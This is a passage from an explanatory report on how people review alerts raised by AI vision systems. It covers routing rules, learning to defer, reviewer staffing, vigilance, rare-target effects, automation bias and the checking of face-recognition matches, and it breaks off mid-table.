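The review band runs from about 39% to 98%. With an infallible reviewer it would run from 5% to 99.5%. Most of the narrowing comes from human error, because at low probabilities the reviewer's occasional wrongful fines outweigh the offences the reviewer finds. If the catch rate is 83%, as with the wallets, the band starts at 67%. An operator who guesses the catch rate will therefore send reviewers the wrong cases.

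The rule also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 60% of the images with a score of 60% show an offence. Many systems produce scores that rank images usefully but are not probabilities, so the operator has to convert them using cases with known answers. The conversion can go out of date. If 1% of images contained a target when the operator calibrated the system, and only 0.1% do now, an image with a score of 50% has about a 9% chance of containing one, even if the targets and the other images look the same. In the example, the system would send that image to a reviewer when dismissing it would be cheaper.

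### Abstention and conformal prediction

A system can also abstain, referring a case to a person instead of answering when its confidence is below a set level. The idea goes back at least to C. K. Chow's work on character recognition in 1957. For a yes-or-no question, abstention is the same as a review band centred on 50%. Abstention is more useful when there are many possible answers, such as a dozen findings on a chest X-ray, because the system only has to compare its confidence in the most likely answer with the set level.

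Calibration alone is not enough to decide which cases a person should see. A system that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to choose between cases. To abstain on the right cases, a system needs to be less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that makes confidence scores more or less extreme, improved calibration but did not help the system choose when to abstain. Methods that changed how cases were ranked by confidence, such as combining several networks, did help.

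This ordering can break down when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images and measured how much accuracy improved when a model abstained on the 10% of images it was least confident about. As the researchers degraded the images, the improvement shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models, abstaining lowered accuracy. The models were confident in their errors, so abstention kept the wrong answers and referred some of the right ones. The same might happen with a roadside camera whose lens has just been scratched, and the operator could not detect the problem from its confidence scores.

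Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. The operator collects calibration cases with known answers that the model did not see in training. Each case is scored by how badly the correct answer fitted the model's output, for instance as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The operator then finds the cut-off below which about 90% of these scores fall. For a new image, the set contains every answer whose score is under the cut-off, and it will include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average.

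*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) turns this into a routing rule. If the set contains exactly one answer, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it chooses a person from a pool of reviewers, based on each reviewer's past mistakes, and sends them the case. The rule doesn't require retraining the model, and an operator can easily add or remove reviewers.

The 90% guarantee covers all cases together, though, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the machine decides alone. Suppose a method checks 1,000 scans and gives a set of possible answers for each. For 400 scans the set contains both "tumour" and "no tumour", so it always includes the correct answer. The other 600 sets contain one answer, and nobody reviews those scans. If 100 sets miss the correct answer, all 100 errors are among these 600 scans, an error rate of 17%. The problem is worse for rare targets. If 1% of scans show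 a tumour, a system could miss every tumour and still meet the 90% guarantee.

The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the calibration cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed on cancer images that it held for data like the calibration set but failed on images from a different source. It also failed when only the mix of diagnoses changed. An operator who knows the new mix, perhaps from patient records, can reweight the calibration cases to match it. There is no simple correction for a new scanner whose images differ in ways nobody has measured.

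### Learning to defer

All of these methods are based on how unsure the machine is and don't account for whether a person would do better. Suppose the software is 70% confident about each of two images. One is so blurred that reviewers are right only 60% of the time, while the other shows a phone half hidden by a hand, which reviewers recognise 95% of the time. Abstention would treat both images the same way, whereas learning to defer would refer only the second to a person. Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag gave it a firmer mathematical basis in 2020.

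The developer trains a classifier and a router together, on images for which both the correct answer and a reviewer's answer are available. During training, the system incurs a penalty for the machine's mistake when it keeps a case and for the person's mistake when it hands the case over. The best possible router then follows a simple rule:

defer if the chance that the person is right ≥ the chance that the machine's best answer is right

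Dividing cases between people and software can save a lot of labour if they are good at different things. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring from scans. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, and the model was better at recognising early scarring. Routing cases between them reduced the number of scans needing a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%.

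The method depends on the experts staying as they were in training. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its analysis assumes fixed conditions and recorded expert answers, and that changes in expert behavior or availability would need a different model. Such changes are normal. In a study of 197 radiologists cited in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026), the share of cancer-free mammograms they judged correctly fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

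Mou and colleagues built a router that takes account of the reviewer's recent record. They tested it on sequences of 50 small photographs of animals and vehicles, with simulated reviewers whose accuracy rose and fell like that of real annotators. For one annotator, whose accuracy dropped sharply after about 30 images, ordinary learning to defer was right 90.4% of the time and the new router 93.7%. The new router did better because it left more images to the machine once the reviewer got worse. When the researchers replayed the annotator's actual answers, the gain was 3.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 6.0). For another annotator, whose simulated gain was under one point, the replay was too small to confirm any gain. The router also improved results on chest X-rays, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to tell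 apart, so those figures do not predict what a hospital would gain.

Such a router reduces human review whenever it estimates that the person is doing badly. This is the wrong response if the machine has also got worse without anyone noticing, and Mou and colleagues recommend that experts keep the power to override it. The router also learns how well the person is doing only from the cases it refers, so if it has almost stopped referring cases, it cannot detect that the person has recovered, for example after lunch. Referring a few cases regardless would provide that information.

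Other researchers have added limits on how much work people can take. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) assigned suspected fraud alerts to analysts who each had a maximum caseload, and weighted missed fraud and wrongly rejected customers differently. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets a reviewer's accuracy depend on how many cases they have already handled, and sets both a minimum and a maximum share of cases for people to decide. The minimum seems valuable for oversight, since a router optimized only for accuracy may gradually stop sending cases to people. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, 2026) deals with reviewers whose availability depends on their shifts and whose accuracy changes over time.

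### How many reviewers

Most routing methods treat a review as having a fixed price, as if another reviewer were always free. A real team has a limited number of hours. Suppose a system sends 2,000 alerts an hour to a review room, and each takes 30 seconds. That is 60,000 seconds of work, or 16.7 hours of work arriving every hour, enough to keep about 17 people busy:

people kept busy = alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ 3,600

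Seventeen reviewers would not be enough in practice, because alerts arrive unevenly and a minute lost when the queue is empty cannot be recovered later. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary around the 30-second average, gives the following:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Alerts that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
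| 17 | 98% | 91% | 82 seconds |
| 18 | 93% | 67% | 15 seconds |
| 20 | 83% | 34% | 3 seconds |
| 25 | 67% | 4% | 0.1 seconds |

Twenty-five people are enough, with some room for breaks and for alerts that take longer to review. But a few long reviews can make alerts wait much longer, even when the average review time stays the same. If 95% of alerts take 20 seconds and 5% take 220, the mean is still 30, but the average wait in a single reviewer's queue is about three times as long as if every alert took exactly 30 seconds. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) shows that AI assistance can reduce the average human time per task across a whole workflow but lengthen the waiting time, because the few failures that come back for correction take so long.

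Now suppose that alerts rise tenfold, to 20,000 an hour. The 25 reviewers can handle 3,000, so 17,000 alerts an hour go unreviewed. To keep up, the team would have to cut its review time from the usual 30 seconds per alert to 4.5, or keep the 30 seconds and grow to at least 167 people. If the surge lasts one hour and the operator keeps the backlog, the team will need 17 hours to clear it, using its normal spare capacity of 1,000 alerts an hour.

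If alerts were independent, the hourly count would typically vary by about 45 around its average of 2,000, so a tenfold surge almost certainly has a shared cause, such as fog, low sun, a faulty software update or a new design of phone holder. The same cause tends to make the alerts less accurate. Suppose 160 of the usual 2,000 alerts are correct, and fog produces 18,000 more that are all false. Precision falls from 8% to 0.8%, and reviewers who take alerts in random order reach only 24 of the 160 real targets. Hiring more reviewers for such an hour would be wasteful. Grouping alerts by camera, location and software version is better, because a reviewer can then look at 50 from one foggy camera, find them all false and suspend that camera.

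For smaller surges, the operator can adjust the thresholds to the length of the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds the cost of congestion to the expected-cost rule, so that a case goes to a person only if the expected cost of the machine's error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it causes for later cases. In the phone camera example, if the queue is long enough that each extra case causes $10 worth of delay, the review band shrinks from 39–98% to 57–96%. Saketos and colleagues tested their method on language models answering questions, with experts who were always right, so it still needs testing on images and with fallible reviewers. They also found that when the system learns the machine's accuracy during use, a few lucky early results can make the machine look reliable. The system then stops referring similar cases,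 so no evidence arrives to correct the mistake. To prevent this, their method assumes the worst accuracy that the evidence so far allows, and so keeps referring cases until there is enough evidence to stop.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, consider what to do when the queue grows, which is a reason to refer fewer cases, while the machine becomes less reliable, which is a reason to refer more. In their model, referring more is right as long as the added harm from the machine's errors outweighs the added congestion. They also identify a limit beyond which no threshold helps, reached when cases too risky for the machine to decide alone arrive faster on average than people can review them. The operator must then either hire more reviewers or accept fewer cases, as a road authority can do by switching off some cameras. Their model, too, assumes that people work equally well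 however long the queue is, so the limit is optimistic.

A further safeguard is a cap on review time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes one for institutions that examine AI-generated material, for example 100 hours a week for all examiners together. Unfinished work carries over:

next week's backlog = this week's backlog + new review work − cap (or zero, if that is negative)

The cap prevents managers from handling a surge by making reviewers hurry, but it doesn't stop the backlog from growing. Cases beyond capacity therefore need a separate route with enough capacity of its own to avoid a second queue.

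### When nobody answers in time

Some cases will reach their time limit before anyone reviews them, and the operator has to decide beforehand what happens to them. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the machine's answer stands when the queue is full. For the traffic camera's 17,000 unreviewed alerts in the foggy hour, this rule would produce about 16,900 wrongful fines, while dismissing the alerts would miss about 136 real offences. The rule also changes the reviewer's role, because by Baum and Laux's definitions a person whose silence counts as approval is on the loop, even if the operator describes them as in the loop. That person is least able to intervene when the queue is longest.

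The right default for a case awaiting review depends on how much harm a delay could do. A fine can wait 17 hours, or lapse, without much harm. A scan can wait for a while, but it should then go to a backup reader and never be recorded as "no disease" by default. A gun alert can wait only seconds, which is why the Kenwood procedure needed a backup verifier. A car can wait for its remote helper once it has stopped somewhere safe, but stopping can be dangerous when many cars do it at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco caused a backlog of requests from robotaxis.

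An operator should record timeouts separately from human decisions, whichever default it chooses. If the software logs an expired case as "approved", the operator's figures will include a review that nobody carried out.

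## How people perform when a machine raises the alerts

Staffing calculations usually assume that reviewers are as accurate after an hour as at the start, and that their accuracy is the same whether one alert in a hundred is real or half are. Psychologists have been testing these assumptions since the 1940s. Many of their participants were students doing simplified tasks, and professional image inspectors do not always behave the same way.

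### Watching for long periods

During the Second World War, British radar operators on patrol aircraft missed submarines late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having people watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours. It moved in equal steps but occasionally jumped twice as far, and they had to report each double jump. They missed about one in six in the first half-hour and about one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Buser (2023) reports in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* that it often appeared within 15 to 20 minutes in later experiments.

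The two main explanations are underload theory, which holds that monotony lets attention drift, and resource theory, which holds that watching is hard work and uses up a limited mental capacity. The first suggests giving watchers more to do, and the second giving them more rest. Buser finds more support for resource theory in the vigilance literature, but neither fits her own subject, airport X-ray screening, very well.

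One reason is that the tasks differ. In a typical vigilance experiment the signal is brief, and anyone who looks away at the wrong moment misses it. An X-ray or a photograph stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Mackworth's result therefore applies more directly to watching live video than to confirming alerts. In one simulation of multi-camera surveillance, participants missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

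Airports have nevertheless built their schedules around the vigilance decrement. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, which Buser believes probably came from laboratory vigilance studies. US screeners have worked to a 30-minute limit, but Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015), at Sandia National Laboratories, could not find where it came from.

To test the European limit, Buser and her colleagues had 71 professional screeners inspect X-rays of cabin bags for an hour in a laboratory. One group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Everyone did the test twice, once with a gun, knife or bomb in half the bags and once with one in an eighth of them. Neither group got worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones over the hour, and the breaks made no difference to how well they did it, but the screeners who worked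 without breaks reported more distress.

A four-month trial at a European airport gave similar results under real working conditions. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to an hour at a time in a quiet room away from the checkpoint, and 19 others kept to the 20-minute limit. The airport measured their hit rate by inserting images of fictional threats among the real bags. The hit rate fell with time only when screeners inspected many images per minute. Screeners also became quicker and sent fewer bags for further inspection as a session went on. But those in the longer sessions could stop early if they felt tired, so the trial does not show that an airport could safely require everyone to work for an hour. An earlier field study by Meuter and Lacherez, which Buser describes, covered sessions of up to 30 minutes and found that the hit rate fell by two percentage points, again only under high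 workload (more than 5.4 images a minute).

The rate at which images arrive therefore seems to matter at least as much as session length. At the 30 seconds per alert assumed in the staffing example, a reviewer handles two images a minute, well below the rate at which Meuter and Lacherez found a decline. A reviewer rushing to clear a backlog at 4.5 seconds per image handles about thirteen a minute.

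In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues, professional screeners became more likely to say "no" between the first and fourth hours. Hits, false alarms and response times all fell, while sensitivity held steady. Rubinstein has proposed that people in such jobs adjust their effort and their standard of evidence as they learn what the work is like, rather than simply running out of attention. Much of what they learn is that targets are very rare.

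### When targets are rare

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did, even though the tools and images were no harder.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect (prevalence is their term for the base rate). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of images contained targets with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "no", a shift in response bias of 1.8 standard deviations. Rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity, the ability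 to tell images with targets from images without them.

A shift in bias alone can produce misses on the scale that Wolfe found. A reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 and no bias misses 11% of targets and wrongly reports a target in 11% of the other images. If c rises to 0.75 while d′ stays the same, the reviewer misses 31% of targets and wrongly reports a target in only 2% of the other images. An operator that tracked only false alarms would conclude that the reviewer had improved.

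When targets are rare, people seem to change how much evidence they need before calling something a target and how long they search before giving up. Eye-tracking studies support the second change, because people look at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Habit may also contribute, since someone who has answered "no" fifty times in a row can press the button before they have finished thinking.

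The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, can be misleading when threats are rare. In Buser's experiment, screeners had a higher d′ when threats were rare, and they also worked faster. People are unlikely to get both better and faster at finding threats when there are fewer of them. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence varies equally in images with and without threats, but in the X-ray images it varied about one and a half times as much when there was a threat. When Buser allowed for this by using a related measure, d<sub>a</sub>, the apparent improvement disappeared.

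Working screeners show the effect as well. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues tested 125 newly trained US airport officers on five sets of simulated bags, only the fourth of which contained many threats. The officers found a larger share of the threats in that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the last set, where threats were rare again. In the studies Caruso and colleagues combined, professionals were no less affected than novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that researchers have also found the effect in radiologists and in drivers looking for hazards, and that it is hard to reduce.

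Some kinds of target can be much rarer than the overall base rate suggests. The psychologist Stephen Mitroff analysed data from a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players have less at stake than airport staff, but a reviewer who reliably spots phones held to the ear may still overlook an unusual offence that comes up once a month.

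Official tests at real checkpoints have found many misses, but they can't show how many happen because threats are rare. Screeners missed 13% of the US aviation regulator's test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2001). IFSEC Global reported that in later undercover tests, officers got mock weapons and explosives through US checkpoints 95% of the time, and more than 70% of the time two years after that. Those undercover tests covered the whole checkpoint, including searches of passengers, so they do not measure X-ray inspection alone.

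The laboratory studies also have limits. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the true average may be below 1.8. Fewer than half of the eligible results came with enough data to include. The shift was also larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that "no" was correct. Most working reviewers get no such feedback, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect on them. But the experiments may also understate the effect in screening, where base rates below 1% are normal, because few of them used rates that low and the shift grew as the gap between the two base rates widened.

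Vision software changes the base rate of targets among the images a reviewer sees. In the million-image example, one image in 10,000 contains a target, but about one alert in twelve does. Staying watchful for targets is therefore much easier for a reviewer who sees only alerts than for someone who reads every image.

Rare targets are also a problem when the software is very accurate. If 98% of alerts are correct, the reviewer's real task is to find the 2% that are not. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes the summary of a similar experiment, in which Wolfe and a colleague put targets in 98% of simulated bags. People's bias reversed, so that they more often reported a target that was absent. They also took much longer to say "no", which suggests that they had some doubts. By the same arithmetic as before, a c of −0.75 instead of zero would lower the reviewer's catch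 rate for false alarms from 89% to 69%. The participants had no advice from a machine to follow, so the bias can arise without trust in automation. An operator that improves its software should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

### Trusting an alarm and trusting its absence

People can trust an alerting system in two ways. They can act when it raises an alarm, which researchers call compliance, and they can carry on with other work while it is silent, which researchers call reliance. An office worker complies with a fire alarm by leaving the building when it sounds, and relies on it by not checking for smoke the rest of the day.

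Errors by an alerting system can reduce both compliance (responding to alerts) and reliance (trusting that nothing is wrong when there is no alert). In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, so people respond slowly or not at all, while misses reduce only reliance, so people keep checking the raw images and have less time for anything else. In an experiment with students by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), however, frequent false alarms reduced both, perhaps because a false alarm is so noticeable that it discredits the whole system.

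Reviewers who see only alerts can learn from experience how far to trust an alert, but they learn almost nothing about how far to trust the system when it raises none. They therefore rarely get a chance to correct their reliance on it.

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined 35 results from 20 studies to estimate how reliable an aid must be to be worth having. They concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. Reliability mattered most when people were busy, which suggests that they depended on a poor aid because they had no attention to spare.

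The 70% figure can't be applied directly to a vision system, though operators sometimes treat it as a pass mark. If reliability means the share of all decisions that are correct, a system that never raised an alert would score 99.99% in the million-image example. The studies also mostly used simple laboratory tasks, often with a second task competing for attention. The estimate does establish that a bad aid can do harm even when people are free to ignore it. Whether a particular aid does harm depends on how well its users perform without it, which the operator has to measure.

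Evidence from workplaces is divided on whether false alarms make people ignore true ones, the "cry wolf" effect. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. About 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99% on the ward needed no action. Nurses who had faced more of these in the previous two hours took longer to respond to the next alarm. These nurses may also have had more work, which would slow their responses too, so the study doesn't prove that distrust of the alarms was the cause.

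Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined nearly 500 alerts of possible collisions at five US air traffic control centres. Almost half were false, but controllers at the centres with more false alerts were no less likely to respond to real ones. Controllers have the aircraft on a screen in front of them and have often noticed the conflict before the alert sounds, whereas a nurse may have to walk to another room to check an alarm. An alert reviewer with a clear image is in a similar position to the controller, but one who receives a text message and has to find the right camera is more like the nurse.

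In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested professional airport screeners with a simulated explosives detector that drew a red frame around possible bombs in X-ray images. They analysed results from 99 screeners, who each judged 534 bags, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. The detector framed 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct.

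The screeners kept paying attention to the alarms and accepted far more of the correct ones than of the wrong ones, although they rated their trust in the detector at only about 3 on a scale of 1 to 7. They also did not rely much on the absence of an alarm. The three groups in the experiment found between 90% and 93% of the bombs, so even if they had accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed. People's stated trust in a system is therefore a poor guide to how they use it.

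The alarms also made screeners miss some weapons. For one group, all the wrong alarms were on harmless bags. For another, they were on bags that held a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, and for the third they were on both. Screeners in the second and third groups found fewer knives, by about eight percentage points. The red frame may have drawn their eyes away from the knife, or they may have stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. Detection of guns, which are easier to see, fell less. So an alert can cause a miss even when the reviewer correctly rejects it, and even when the missed object is one the software was not meant to find. A reviewer checking for a phone could overlook an unbelted passenger in the same way. Huegli and colleagues expect the harm to be greater at real checkpoints, where weapons are much rarer than in their test.

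### Following the machine too readily

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which tends to be the difficult and unusual cases. Operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. That takes more skill than routine operation, but they now get less practice. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

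Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and offered an argument rather than an experiment. The airport studies suggest that her half-hour limit is too strict for people who have to make a decision about every image. The rest of her argument fits image review well. When a system handles the clear cases and refers the doubtful ones, its reviewers see many blurred and half-hidden objects but few ordinary images to compare them with, and they may seldom learn whether their decisions were right.

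Overseers can also fail by not looking. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that people with several things to do give less attention to whatever seems to be working. They therefore do little checking of a reliable system, and because this rarely causes trouble, the habit grows stronger. Sometimes people look at the evidence without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice did not remove the problem. Competition between tasks can't be the whole explanation, because a later review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people who had only one task, such as interpreting a heart trace (cited in Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*).

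Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two kinds. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine without looking at evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, the person has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both require that the evidence was practically accessible. If a reviewer has three seconds per image, or the only useful photograph is in another database, the error is not automation bias by this definition, and whoever arranged the work is at fault.

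In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system that gave advice. When the advice was wrong, they made more errors in simple cases than students who had no advice. Errors of omission, such as overlooking a problem because no warning appeared, rose by 33.3%. Errors of commission, in which the student acted on bad advice, rose by 65.8%. One reason was that the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake.

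Trained professionals make such errors too. In a 1992 flight-simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire, contradicting the cockpit instruments. Three-quarters did so, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. The study does not show whether these pilots failed to read the instruments or read and discounted them, so either kind of bias could explain the errors.

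To show that a machine's advice led people to drop a more accurate judgement, researchers have to record that judgement before people see the advice. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 estimates, the experts replaced their own figure with the AI's. This made 29 estimates more accurate and 38 less accurate. The study reports those 38, or 7% of all estimates, as the rate of automation bias. Time pressure did not make these errors more common, but it made them larger.

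The experts in the pathology study may have deferred because they were sensibly unsure of themselves, rather than biased. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this objection, since the study did not account for the experts' confidence. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance justifies, however unsure the person feels. That seems right as a definition, but the study gives it only weak support. The split of 38 losses to 29 gains could easily be chance, so the experts may have been about as likely to gain as to lose by deferring. Counting only the losses as bias, after the fact, makes deference look worse than it was.

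An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), also cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, gives stronger evidence. Participants played a game in which they decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing that stranger's earlier choices. Of those who judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated anyway. When advice labelled as coming from an AI recommended cooperating, 44% did. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labelled as coming from a human expert. Participants had no record of the AI's accuracy to justify the difference.

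The two kinds of bias need different treatment. Making the evidence easier to see may help people who have not looked at it, but it will do little for people who have looked and still think the machine is more likely to be right.

### Rejecting good advice

Many people also discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is still more accurate than they are. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found a version of it when nearly 275 students looked for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of a human or automated aid. Most expected the automated aid to do better than the human one, but they tended to prefer their own judgement and neglected the automated aid more than the human one.

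To counter automation bias, an operator could reward reviewers for disagreeing with the machine. Reviewers would then accept less of its wrong advice but also reject more of its correct advice, unless they got better at telling the two apart. The airport screeners managed to do this with explosives alarms, probably because they already knew what a bomb looks like on an X-ray.

### When the combination beats the better of the two

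If people sometimes accept bad advice and reject good advice, adding a person to a machine could improve or worsen its results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone. But they performed 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. In tasks where people chose from a fixed set of answers, as most image reviewers do, this gap was 0.27 standard deviations.

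The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone by 0.54. Explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant made no significant difference.

In one of these studies, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, more than either alone. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

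A rough calculation supports this. It assumes that there are two possible answers, that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the person settles every disagreement. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have settled about 86% of disagreements correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. On the hotel reviews, they settled only about 60% correctly, compared with 69% if they had always sided with the AI. They rejected good advice too often to do as well as the AI, but they still did much better than they would have without it.

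Results varied widely between experiments, so an average can't predict what a particular operator will find. Most also scored overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, even if average accuracy falls somewhat. For example, a police force might accept a few more missed matches to avoid one wrongful arrest. Where the law requires a human decision, the machine can't be used alone, so the relevant comparison is between a person using the machine and a person working without it.

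Some later work is consistent with the discouraging average. In the earlier face-matching experiments that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) reviews, people assisted by AI were never more accurate than the AI alone. As vision software improves, there will probably be more tasks where the software is more accurate than the reviewer and letting the reviewer overrule it freely lowers average accuracy.

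In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and think the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. A typical experiment consisted of one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions with feedback. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (by 0.12). Without feedback they did worse (by 0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero.

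The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations were associated with a gain of 0.30 when people received feedback, though this too could have been zero, and with a loss of 0.31 when they didn't. An explanation can make even a wrong answer more persuasive, and people may need feedback to tell which explanations to believe. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge.

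This conflicts with the evidence on rare targets, where feedback after every image strengthened the bias towards "no", but both findings could be true. People learn from the cases they get feedback on, and when almost all the answers are the same, they mainly learn to expect that answer. To learn when the machine is wrong, reviewers probably need feedback on a set of cases that includes plenty of its errors. Ordinary work doesn't provide such a set when the machine is accurate.

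Another approach is to combine judgments that people and AI systems make separately, so that people don't have to judge the AI's advice. In more than 95% of the comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. A study described in the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* instead combined separate diagnoses from people and AI systems, using more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written case descriptions. The mixed groups were more accurate than either people or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. The cases were text, not images. The method also takes as much human time as any independent parallel review, so a road authority could use it at most for the images that the software flags.

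## Checking face recognition matches

A reviewer checking a face match usually has to decide whether two photographs show the same stranger. People are much worse at this than at recognising a friend in a bad photograph, so the job can seem easier than it is. The software makes it harder because it searches thousands or millions of faces and passes on the most similar, so its wrong matches are lookalikes.

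### Pairs, lists and live alerts

Some reviewers check a single pair of faces. At an airport, software compares a traveller's face with their passport photograph, and an officer may check the result. The traveller is present and can answer questions or show another document.

Other operators choose from a list. Police submit a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, and the software ranks the most similar faces in a database. An operator compares the picture with each candidate and picks one or none. The suspect may not be in the database, so "none" may well be the right answer, but a search without a similarity threshold still returns the closest lookalikes.

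In live recognition, a camera scans passers-by and compares their faces with a watchlist of people the police want to find. After an alert, an officer has a few seconds to compare two pictures and decide whether to stop someone who is walking away.

The three jobs differ in how many chances the software has had to find a lookalike. The false match rate is the false-alarm rate for a single comparison between two people's faces, so

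expected false matches in one search = other people's photographs in the database × false match rate

At a false match rate of one in a million, a border officer would almost never see a false match. Britain's Police National Database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. At the same rate, one search of it would produce about 16 false matches.

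### Catching the software's false matches

Edakoth and colleagues tested how many such errors people catch by showing 801 volunteers false matches from four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They used passport-style photographs of about 2,100 people, which gave nearly nine million pairs showing different people. For each algorithm, they found the thresholds at which it would wrongly match one pair in 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million. These four thresholds formed three score ranges, and the researchers took the three highest-scoring pairs from each range.

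Every volunteer judged twelve pairs from one algorithm, nine of different people and three of the same person. They answered on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" the people were different to "absolutely certain" they were the same. They had no training in comparing faces and no time limit, and most finished within ten minutes. Nobody told them what the software had decided.

In the loosest interval, the volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches, and their d′ was 1.81. In the strictest, they wrongly accepted 21%, and their d′ was 1.24. The share wrongly accepted more than doubled, while detection fell from about 91% to 79%. Edakoth and colleagues mistakenly write at one point that detection "dropped by more than half".

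A hundred million comparisons, as when a camera checks 10,000 passers-by against a watchlist of 10,000, would give the following:

| False match rate | False matches in the interval | Wrongly accepted | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
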